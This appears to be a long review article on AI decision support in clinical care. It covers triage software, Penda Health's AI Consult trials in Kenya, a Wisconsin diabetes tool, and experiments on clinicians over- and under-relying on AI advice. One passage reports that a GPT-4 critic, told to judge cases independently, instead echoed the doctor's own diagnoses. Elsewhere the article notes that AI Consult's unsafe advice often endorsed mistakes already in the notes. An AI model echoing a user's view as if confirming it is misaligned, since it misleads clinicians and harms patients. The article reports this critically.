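At a clinic for patients on blood-thinning drugs, the software recommended a dose and a date for the next visit. Nurses accepted both in only 6 of 26 routine consultations. One reason was that the software allowed at most six weeks between visits, while the clinic saw stable patients every eight weeks. But nurses also kept the old dose when they could explain an odd blood result, such as when a usually stable patient had missed a tablet or been drinking. They asked these patients to come back sooner for another test. This is a careful way to overrule the software, since the early test would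 reveal a mistake. Dowding and colleagues nevertheless warn that routine overriding could increase errors and variation in care, which such systems are supposed to reduce.

The walk-in centre had software originally designed for telephone triage. Nurses there said it lacked suitable algorithms for many of the conditions they saw, made them start with very basic questions, and could not accept everything they found when they examined a patient. They could override its conclusion, but some adjusted their answers instead. One nurse said, "I end up almost engineering the answers", because she knew what the software would advise if she entered the true answer.

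For a patient safety team, it is worse for nurses to enter false answers to get the result they want than to override the software openly. An override records the nurse's disagreement, and 20 overrides about the same complaint would suggest a fault in the algorithm. False answers leave an inaccurate patient history and make it look as if the nurse and the software agreed.

### How far opinions differ

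Health staff may be less wary than these interviews suggest. In *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage*, Petrica, Marza and colleagues (2026) surveyed 151 people with medical or technical backgrounds and classed 39 as cautious, 35 as enthusiastic and 77 as balanced in their general attitude to AI. Each group included both health and technology people. Of the 82 with a medical background, only eight said that AI could play no role in emergency triage, and six of those were in the cautious group.

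The exact split deserves little weight. The researchers set their statistical method to produce three groups, and the groups overlap. The scale for negative attitudes gave inconsistent results. The Romanian-led team found respondents by asking professionals to pass the survey on to others. Of the 151 respondents, 61 were still students and only 24 worked or trained in emergency medicine. Although the survey is decent evidence that opinion varies widely within each profession, it can't reliably show what triage nurses think.

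### Designs for patients who do not fit

The interviews support three changes to triage tools, though none of the studies compared a tool with and without them.

Free text has the best support, because the Swedish staff asked for it and then used it more than anything else on the screen. It should reach the clinician in the patient's own words, since a summary might leave out a detail such as the aching jaw. Tests by Srirag's team also suggest that a model given the whole story can still rate the patient based on the opening line. For patients who write only "a fever", follow-up questions like those the Shanghai nurse wanted would help more than a bigger text box.

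A visible "does not fit" option would let a nurse or patient indicate that none of the listed complaints is right. The English walk-in centre, the missing descriptions in the university hospital and the Norwegian tools that needed a clear symptom all support adding one. When someone chooses this option, a person should assess the patient, and the software should not assign a low rating by default. Relying on the software alone to recognise such patients looks risky, because Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *ELICITED*, found that a model can rate a very urgent patient far too low even when its reported confidence is no lower than usual.

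Overriding a recommended urgency should take a click or two and a short reason, so that nurses don't need to change their answers to get the rating they want. The Shanghai interviews suggest that an override button is not enough if nobody has said who may use it. The Dutch telephone service lets triage assistants depart from the recommended urgency after consulting the GP on duty. This is safer than letting them decide alone, but it is slower, so a busy assistant may leave a doubtful rating unchanged.

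Hospitals can also make some care independent of the triage level. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, studied 5,929 American emergency patients. Under-triage delayed drug orders by 33 minutes for people with a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. For one major type of heart attack, it made no clear difference to when staff ordered the key tests, probably because these patients get a rapid heart tracing whatever their triage level. A patient who reports only nausea would benefit from this routine only if staff thought to include her.

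## Decision support in primary care: Nairobi and Wisconsin

AI Consult uses a language model to generate feedback on what clinicians write during a visit. It is part of the record system at Penda Health, a private company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its users say it improves their care, and outside physicians who reviewed their notes mostly agree, but a randomised trial published in June 2026 did not show that patients did better. Staff at three clinics in Wisconsin were much less positive about an earlier AI tool for diabetes.

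Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who study for three years, work under supervision for another, and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. One of them, Vyonne Njeri, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often without a specialist to consult.

### One visit with AI Consult

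*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works. The clinician types notes as usual. Whenever she moves on from one of five sections (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines), the record system sends everything entered so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model also receives a summary of relevant guidelines, details of how Penda works, and examples of minor and serious problems. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

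- Green means no concerns, and a tick appears.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a possible danger to the patient. A pop-up appears, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing, but she can then leave her plan unchanged.

In one example from OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), a patient's blood test showed a low haemoglobin level and unusually small red cells, but the clinician had entered only bacterial tonsillitis as the diagnosis. AI Consult pointed out the anaemia and suggested looking for the cause, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the record. AI Consult's response did not mention that the test for group A streptococcus, the usual bacterial cause of tonsillitis, was negative.

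A green tick also gives only limited reassurance. When physicians later reviewed a sample of visits, they found treatment errors in 34% of those that ended with a green tick for treatment and in 68% of those that ended in red. A clinician who takes green to mean the plan is safe could easily make an error of omission.

AI Consult has a supporting role, because nothing happens to the patient unless the clinician decides it. As in the critiquing systems of the 1980s, the clinician commits to a plan before the software comments. Penda first tried running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but this was often too late, because clinicians had already explained the plan to the patient and felt uncomfortable taking it back.

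### The first version and its button

In the first version, which Penda introduced in February 2024, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. In the study's interviews and group discussions with 42 staff, including 26 clinical officers and four nurses, seven people recalled scepticism or a fear that the tool would replace them, which faded with training and support from colleagues.

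Some clinicians pressed the button only for difficult cases. The researchers considered this a weakness, because a clinician who is confident but wrong will not ask for help. Staff also complained that the tool recommended drugs unavailable in Kenya, and one said it had mistaken a local cough syrup for an antibiotic.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 in which clinicians had used the button. In 62% of these visits, the advice changed nothing in the notes. The physicians found a safety concern in the clinicians' first notes in 547 visits, and the advice led the clinicians to remove or reduce the risk in 118 of these (22%). The advice was potentially harmful in 115 visits, and clinicians adopted at least part of it in 67 of these (58%). Follow-up reviews found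 that no patient was harmed as a result.

On these figures, clinicians were more than twice as likely to follow bad advice as good advice. Wrong answers from language models have misled physicians in experiments, but this comparison probably overstates how readily these clinicians were misled. In most of the advice that reviewers considered a major safety concern, the model had left something out or endorsed a mistake already in the notes, rather than introducing a new one. Clinicians could "follow" such advice just by leaving their plans alone, whereas following good advice meant changing them.

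### The 2026 trial

Penda switched to the automatic version in January 2025. The best evidence on it is *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at the 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

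Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the mix of clinics differed between the groups. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. Michigan Public reported a "23% decrease in treatment failures" without mentioning that the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool.

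The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. A smaller benefit is still possible, and their estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, said a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

The tool improved what clinicians wrote. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult as without it. The odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. However, the trial found no clear improvement in antibiotic prescribing for fever, or in the care of high blood pressure or child malnutrition. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a real effect. Or the tool may have improved the notes more than the care.

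The comparison group may also have learned from AI Consult before the trial. Penda's clinicians had been able to use the first version since early 2024, and the trial began only days after another study of the automatic version ended. If they had picked up better habits, the trial would understate how much the tool could help clinicians who had never used it.

### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

That other study, by Korom and colleagues, ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025 at 15 of the clinics. Penda randomly assigned AI Consult to half of the clinicians at each clinic, and the analysis covered 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without. The published total of 39,849 visits is probably 270 too high because two digits were swapped in the visit count for the AI group. The paper's table lists 20,589 visits for that group, which makes the total 39,579, while OpenAI reports 20,859 visits for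 the group.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The error rates below are calculated from the study's published reductions and apply to the main period, from March onwards.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction, main period | Relative reduction, first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
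| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 4% |

The physicians found a treatment error in about half of visits even when clinicians had AI Consult. Some of these errors were matters of opinion, because two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained one. The physicians also judged care from the notes, without seeing the patients. By the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult wrote notes about a fifth longer than their colleagues', and a fuller note can make the same care look better. This probably matters most for history-taking, where the reduction in errors was largest.

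When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, but in the later trial the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

Penda's safety reports include two deaths that the right response to the tool's warnings might have prevented. One patient was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the comparison group and could not see the warnings. The other was a baby with low oxygen, whose clinician had AI Consult. The tool produced several red alerts, but this was early in the roll-out, when they did not always appear on the screen, so the clinician may not have seen them.

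OpenAI makes the model, paid for the 2025 study, selected the physicians who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Penda built the tool, AI Consult, and employs many of the study's other authors. The 2026 trial was more independent. The Gates Foundation funded it, and OpenAI had no part in its design or analysis. OpenAI had, however, given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing AI Consult, and two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda.

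### Getting clinicians to act on warnings

During the first month, clinicians often ignored red alerts. Penda tracked this with a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last response on at least one topic was red. The tool also ran for the comparison group without showing clinicians its alerts, so Penda could calculate the rate for both groups. At first it was 35–40% in both, which suggests that seeing the alerts made little difference.

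Penda then improved the tool, which had been slow when many clinicians used it at once and had raised alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, even though Penda does not routinely take them. From March, Penda also had respected colleagues at each clinic explain the tool and coach others. Training sessions went through real cases in which a red alert had improved care, and managers sent each clinician their own left-in-red rate and showed how it ranked against their colleagues' rates.

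The rate in the AI group fell to 20%, while it stayed near 40% in the comparison group. The reduction in treatment errors also grew, from 4% in the first month to 13% in the main period. Coaching probably helped, but the study cannot separate its effect from those of a faster tool, fewer pointless alerts and growing familiarity. Coaching also did not work for everyone, since the rates of the clinicians who ignored the most alerts got worse again towards the end.

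The ranking casts doubt on the claim that clinicians remained free to ignore the advice. One clinician complained of getting a red alert for prescribing an injection even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Overruling the alert would be good medicine here, but it would count against the clinician in the ranking. A clinician under this pressure might give up a sound plan, or reword the notes until the warning cleared, much as the English walk-in nurse "engineered" her answers.

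There is some indirect evidence that clinicians learned to satisfy the software. Ratings of the visits by OpenAI's models showed larger improvements than physicians' ratings did, including a 22% reduction in treatment errors when GPT-4.1 was the rater. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may be because a language model had also been assessing the clinicians' notes during the visits.

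The 2026 trial added no incentives to use the tool. Its panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought 72% of these responses were unjustified. Even if those responses included every case in which the clinician followed the advice fully, the panel must have disagreed with at least 521 of the 805 decisions to reject some or all of it.

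By the panel's standard, under-reliance was a much bigger problem than over-reliance. But the panel worked from written records, which may not show when a clinical officer rejected advice because the drug was out of stock or the patient could not afford it.

### What Penda's clinicians said

At the end of the 2025 study, 36 of the 57 clinicians who had AI Consult answered an anonymous survey. All 36 said the tool improved the quality of their care, and 75% said the improvement was substantial. But only 42% were very satisfied with the tool, and the other 58% were somewhat satisfied.

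Several clinicians wanted the advice to match Kenyan guidelines and locally available drugs. Others complained of too many prompts, recommendations that kept changing during a visit, and the amount of detail they had to type. One said the tool marked a plan as incomplete when the clinician gave a single immediate dose. The 21 clinicians who did not reply may have been less enthusiastic, and those who did were assessing a tool that their employer was actively promoting.

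Njeri's account is more measured than the survey. She finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and says the rest are seldom wrong. She also describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, whom she would have sent home with a diagnosis of a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate, which she could have ignored without opening, prompted her to listen to his heart, and she heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

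### Three clinics in Wisconsin

Romero-Brufau, Wyatt and colleagues (2020), in *A lesson in implementation*, surveyed staff at three primary care clinics before and after the introduction of an AI tool for diabetes. The tool identified patients at risk of poor blood sugar control and recommended ways to reduce the risk. According to HealthExec's *AI-based clinical decision support unloved in practice*, the researchers were from the Mayo Clinic and the staff included physicians, nurses and social workers.

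Staff completed 45 surveys before the tool arrived and 38 afterwards. Favourable answers about whether care was well coordinated rose from 11 to 21, and unfavourable ones fell from 14 to 3. Yet only 14% of users would recommend the tool. They most liked that it got the team talking about patients' needs, which 14 people (52% of those who commented) mentioned. They least liked its advice, which they often found poorly tailored, inappropriate or not useful.

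HealthExec presents staff's answers about coordination as opinions about the tool itself, and so reports that most staff came to like it. The original figures are less contradictory. Staff valued the conversations that the tool started, but any list of high-risk patients could have started these, even if its recommendations were poor.

The study is small and has no comparison group. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026), a review of 11 studies including this one, reports that the study covered only about a month before the change and a month after. All 11 studies had a high risk of bias or worse, and none reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI, overrode it or relied on it, which makes Penda's figures on red alerts unusually informative.

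### Why the reactions differed

The two groups differed widely when asked similar questions about recommending their tools. Penda's clinicians gave AI Consult a net promoter score of 78. This score is the percentage of respondents who rate their likelihood of recommending a product at 9 or 10 out of 10, minus the percentage who rate it at 6 or lower, so at least 78% gave AI Consult a 9 or 10. In Wisconsin, 14% would recommend their tool.

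The quality of the advice is the most direct explanation, because the Wisconsin staff cited it themselves. The tools also had different purposes. AI Consult checks whether today's notes, tests and prescriptions are consistent, and most of what it needs is in the record. The Wisconsin tool was meant to improve blood sugar control, which depends on what a patient eats, can afford and is willing to do, much of which goes unrecorded. Romero-Brufau and his co-authors concluded that AI may be poorly suited to these personal and social aspects of care.

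Timing probably contributed too. The Wisconsin staff judged their tool after about a month. At Penda, clinicians were using the first version in only a small share of visits after a month, and in 2025 they were still ignoring many of the automatic version's red alerts. A survey at either point might have been less favorable. Penda also had a year of complaints about the first version to learn from before it built the second.

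The effect of training is harder to judge. Penda's coaching coincided with clinicians acting on more warnings, but the company surveyed them only at the end, so it is unclear whether coaching made them like the tool more. Coaching would not have made the Wisconsin tool useful if its recommendations were as unsuitable as staff said.

Interrupting clinicians less may help, but it cannot be the whole explanation. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 54 randomised trials, found that decision support with neutral or mixed results often relied on alerts that interrupted clinicians and demanded a response. AI Consult also does this with its red alerts, though not with its green and yellow responses.

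The two surveys also had different respondents. A clinical officer who sees patients alone has more use for a second opinion than someone in a team of physicians, nurses and social workers. In Nairobi, 13 of the staff in Obong’o's study said the first version saved them time they would have spent consulting colleagues, whereas in Wisconsin the tool's main attraction was that it got colleagues talking to each other. Neither study reveals much about nurses. One of the four nurses in Obong’o's study said they mostly used AI Consult in antenatal care and found it especially useful after the clinician had assessed the patient.

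## Experiments on whether clinicians over-rely on AI advice

Penda's reviewers had to judge from the notes whether a clinician was right to ignore an alert. In an experiment, researchers know which advice is wrong, so they can check whether clinicians who are free to reject it do so. Most experiments find that some clinicians give up correct answers for wrong ones. But clinicians also reject a lot of good advice, and several comparisons suggest that AI working alone does at least as well as a doctor who uses it.

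### How to measure over-reliance and under-reliance

Researchers often record a clinician's answer, show the AI's advice, and then let the clinician change the answer. In an invented example, a doctor answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, then sees advice from a program that is right on 85 of them.

| Doctor's first answer | Program's advice | Questions | Right at the end | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
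| Right | Right | 62 | 62 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | 23 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | | 100 | 82 | 18 |

The doctor changed three of eight right answers to follow wrong advice, an over-reliance rate of 38%. She also kept eight of 23 wrong answers despite right advice, an under-reliance rate of 35%.

Her score rose from 70 to 82, but this net gain doesn't show her three new mistakes. If she had accepted all the advice, she would have scored 85, despite an over-reliance rate of 100%. If she had always known when to switch to the program's answer, she would have scored 93. A low over-reliance rate is not enough to show that a doctor uses the program well, because a doctor can achieve it by ignoring the program.

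When a study asks doctors for an answer before and after they see the AI's advice, some would correct a mistake on the second look even without the advice, and others may stick to their first answer because they have already committed to it. Researchers can avoid both problems by giving different advice to randomly chosen groups and asking each doctor for only one answer, but then they can't tell which answers the advice changed.

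### Skin questions with citations

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded the answers of 46 physicians in dermatology before and after they received advice from CORA. This system searches guidelines and a textbook, picks an answer with an LLM and cites the passages it used. The physicians came from 21 countries, and 20 of the physicians had at least ten years' experience after residency.

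Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for 736 decisions in all. After giving a first answer, they saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own. Some of CORA's answers and citations were wrong. The researchers had not planted these mistakes, and the invitation did not warn physicians about them.

Some of the figures below follow by subtraction from the published counts.

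| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | | 736 | 608 |

The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 37 improving and one getting worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Six of those 23 had matched CORA's answer, so the physicians were not following its advice when they changed them. Perhaps they found the citations unconvincing.

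When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 decisions (35%). When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, the physician kept the wrong answer in 61 of 171 (36%). The two rates are almost the same, but under-reliance led to more than three times as many wrong answers as over-reliance, because CORA was usually right. Bjelogrlic and colleagues also cite controlled studies of second-opinion systems in which rejecting good advice was more common than accepting bad advice.

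The physicians' decisions depended heavily on the citations.

| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA's answer | No passage seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a wrong answer when CORA was right | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

It was reasonable for physicians to pay attention to the citations and switch to CORA's answer, since CORA was right in 121 of the 144 decisions in the column with apparent support. But a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact that settles the question. In 15 of 23 decisions, physicians read a passage like this, thought it supported CORA's wrong answer and gave up their own correct one.

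This is a problem for the American legal test, which depends on whether a professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. These physicians had just reviewed the cited basis passage by passage and were misled by it.

The 35% in the table is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also did not vary the citations at random, and physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already doubted her own answer may have found the passage more convincing. Her doubt would then have partly caused both the rating and the switch.

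The study also had no group that looked up guidelines without AI or simply thought again, so some of the improvement may not have been due to CORA. The researchers used only questions for which the search had found enough material, less than half of the original set. Every physician had to rate the passages before continuing, whereas the British prescribers deciding about antibiotics seldom opened the explanations. Doctors in a clinic might find citations reassuring without reading them.

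### Deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can plant errors in AI advice and randomly assign which clinicians receive it. Qazi and colleagues did this in Pakistan in 2025 for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

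Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained planted errors in three of the six cases. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the errors lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the other three.

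The trial shows that trained physicians are still vulnerable to flawed AI advice, but it does not measure how much the training helped, because no untrained physicians took part. It also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the errors made physicians perform worse than they would have alone. Those given flawed advice may have scored lower partly because they got useful help on only three cases.

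Dratsch and colleagues' 2023 experiment on mammograms (breast X-rays) found a larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. To establish trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

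| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. These figures compare radiologists' performance with good and bad advice, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done without advice.

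*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine readers assessed brain scans with and without AI marks. They were looking for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only seven of 30 when the AI had falsely marked something. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. This is direct evidence of automation bias among inexperienced readers, though there were apparently only three readers at each level of experience.

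Whether clinicians catch an AI's mistake probably depends on its size as well as their experience. In the simulated intensive care study, doctors said they would have stopped most of the unsafe doses. A dangerous dose is easier to recognise than a BI-RADS rating that is slightly too high.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a systematically biased model. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the biased advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. In the later intensive care experiments, explanations also had little effect on what doctors did.

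### When wrong advice is rare

An accurate program can make over-reliance look rarer than it is. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and in 12 of those 120 it led the pathologist into an error. That is 0.2% of all assisted readings but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong. The 10% is the better measure of how pathologists respond to bad advice, although some of them may have got the other cases wrong on their own.

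*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, found automation bias at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but it did bring participants' answers closer to the AI's wrong output. This partly supports the FDA's view that urgency increases automation bias. The experiment recorded few cases of the bias, so it could have missed a change in frequency.

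There is less evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, looked for signs that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments. A statistical test could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors without it. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but the test could have missed doctors occasionally adopting a wrong diagnosis.

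### Warning doctors about doubtful advice

Software might be able to warn doctors about wrong advice they would otherwise miss. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. They evaluated six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light colour and a score averaged from three different LLMs.

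The group with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit may be smaller in practice, because researchers had inserted these errors and other models would probably detect them. Models can also miss the same error, and then a wrong recommendation could get a green light.

### Withholding predictions

Software can hide a prediction that is probably wrong and ask the clinician to decide alone. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians from nine American states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. Some experts in the Dutch transparency interviews wanted something similar for patients outside a model's tested range.

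The clinicians worked through written cases drawn from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't get enough oxygen into the blood or remove enough carbon dioxide. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these or none, so each case required three treatment decisions. Everyone began with three cases without AI. For the next six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either all of the AI's predictions or only those the system did not withhold. In place of a withheld prediction, the second group saw a message that the model "defers to you".

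The results below cover only the predictions that the system marked for withholding, about 89% of which were wrong.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Clinicians were 12 points less accurate when they saw the wrong predictions than when they decided without AI, which is clearer evidence of harm than Qazi's comparison of good and bad advice. Hiding the predictions recovered some of that loss. It prevented the increase in unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed about as many needed ones as when they saw the wrong predictions.

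Clinicians may have interpreted a hidden prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it was not one. Or the visible predictions may have drawn their attention away from other causes. If the screen shows that heart failure is likely and gives no prediction for pneumonia, a clinician might give diuretics, which help the body get rid of fluid, and forget antibiotics.

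That is a serious drawback, because missing a treatment in respiratory failure may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one. The test also favored the software, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide and so caught every wrong prediction, which no real system could do.

Experience with decision support tools may help. Among clinicians who had used one before, the share of missed treatments was two percentage points higher with hidden predictions than without AI, compared with 13 points higher among those who had not. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and Jabbour and colleagues did not test these subgroup differences statistically.

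### Whether the doctor or the AI should go first

In both ATTENDING and AI Consult, the clinician gives a plan before the system comments on it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared this order with the reverse in a randomised trial of 70 American physicians. The trial used a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnoses with the doctor's and critiqued both. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on written cases, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and those using only ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases scored 75%.

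The overall difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The AI was better than the unaided doctors at these cases, so more influence from it would tend to raise their scores. With a less accurate model, seeing the AI's opinion first could lower them. The AI's advice contained no deliberate errors, so the trial can't show which order better protects against wrong advice.

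Asking the doctor first made the model more likely to repeat her diagnoses, even though the researchers had told it to analyse each case independently before considering them. In a sample of cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, compared with 3% when it had not. A doctor with a wrong diagnosis could therefore mistake the model's repetition of it for independent confirmation.

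Developers could prevent this by giving the model the doctor's answer only after it has produced its own. AI Consult may have a similar problem, since the unsafe advice from its first version often endorsed a mistake already in the notes.

After doctors gave their own answers and then saw the AI's opinion, they improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. In the published version, Everett and colleagues call the results exploratory because the doctors worked on written cases instead of seeing patients.

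### Loss of skill after routine use

Hour-long experiments can't show whether doctors lose skills they no longer practise, a common worry in the AMA's survey. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies, camera examinations of the bowel. As Bjelogrlic and colleagues summarise it, the doctors detected less without AI after routine exposure to it.

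eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* gets the order of events right in its headline, but an observational study can't establish that AI caused the decline. The later patients may have had fewer growths to find, or the doctors may have been busier. It would take a longer experiment to separate these explanations, with some doctors randomly assigned to use AI for months and all of them tested without it afterwards.

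If AI weakens doctors' skills, it makes them worse at noticing its mistakes. Over-reliance could then grow over the years, even if doctors resist wrong advice quite well when a tool is new.

### The case for letting AI decide alone

In Chanda and colleagues' study, giving physicians the final say made the answers worse, contrary to the assumption behind the professional bodies' preference for a supporting role. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), while the physicians who used it were right in 608. When they rejected its advice, they kept 31 right answers of their own and 61 wrong ones. They also changed six right answers that matched CORA's to wrong ones.

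Earlier trials with GPT-4 found similar results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to an LLM. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that those with access scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access.

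Goh's team then tested 92 physicians on patient management decisions, such as weighing the risks of tests and treatments. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, report that GPT-4 improved the physicians' scores but made them spend more time on each case. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the physicians who used it. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI alone averaged 87%, slightly but not clearly better than doctors who saw its advice either before or after making their own assessment.

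In the essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026), the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors used such results to argue against keeping AI in a supporting role. They write that LLMs already match or beat doctors at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. Once AI is consistently better at a task, they argue, a human who corrects it "is likely to worsen rather than improve" its performance.

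Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out the evidence cited by Emanuel and his co-authors, including a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people with AI improved results where the people were better alone, but reduced accuracy where the AI was better alone. They blame the loss of skills and people's distrust of algorithms, which is strongest among highly trained experts.

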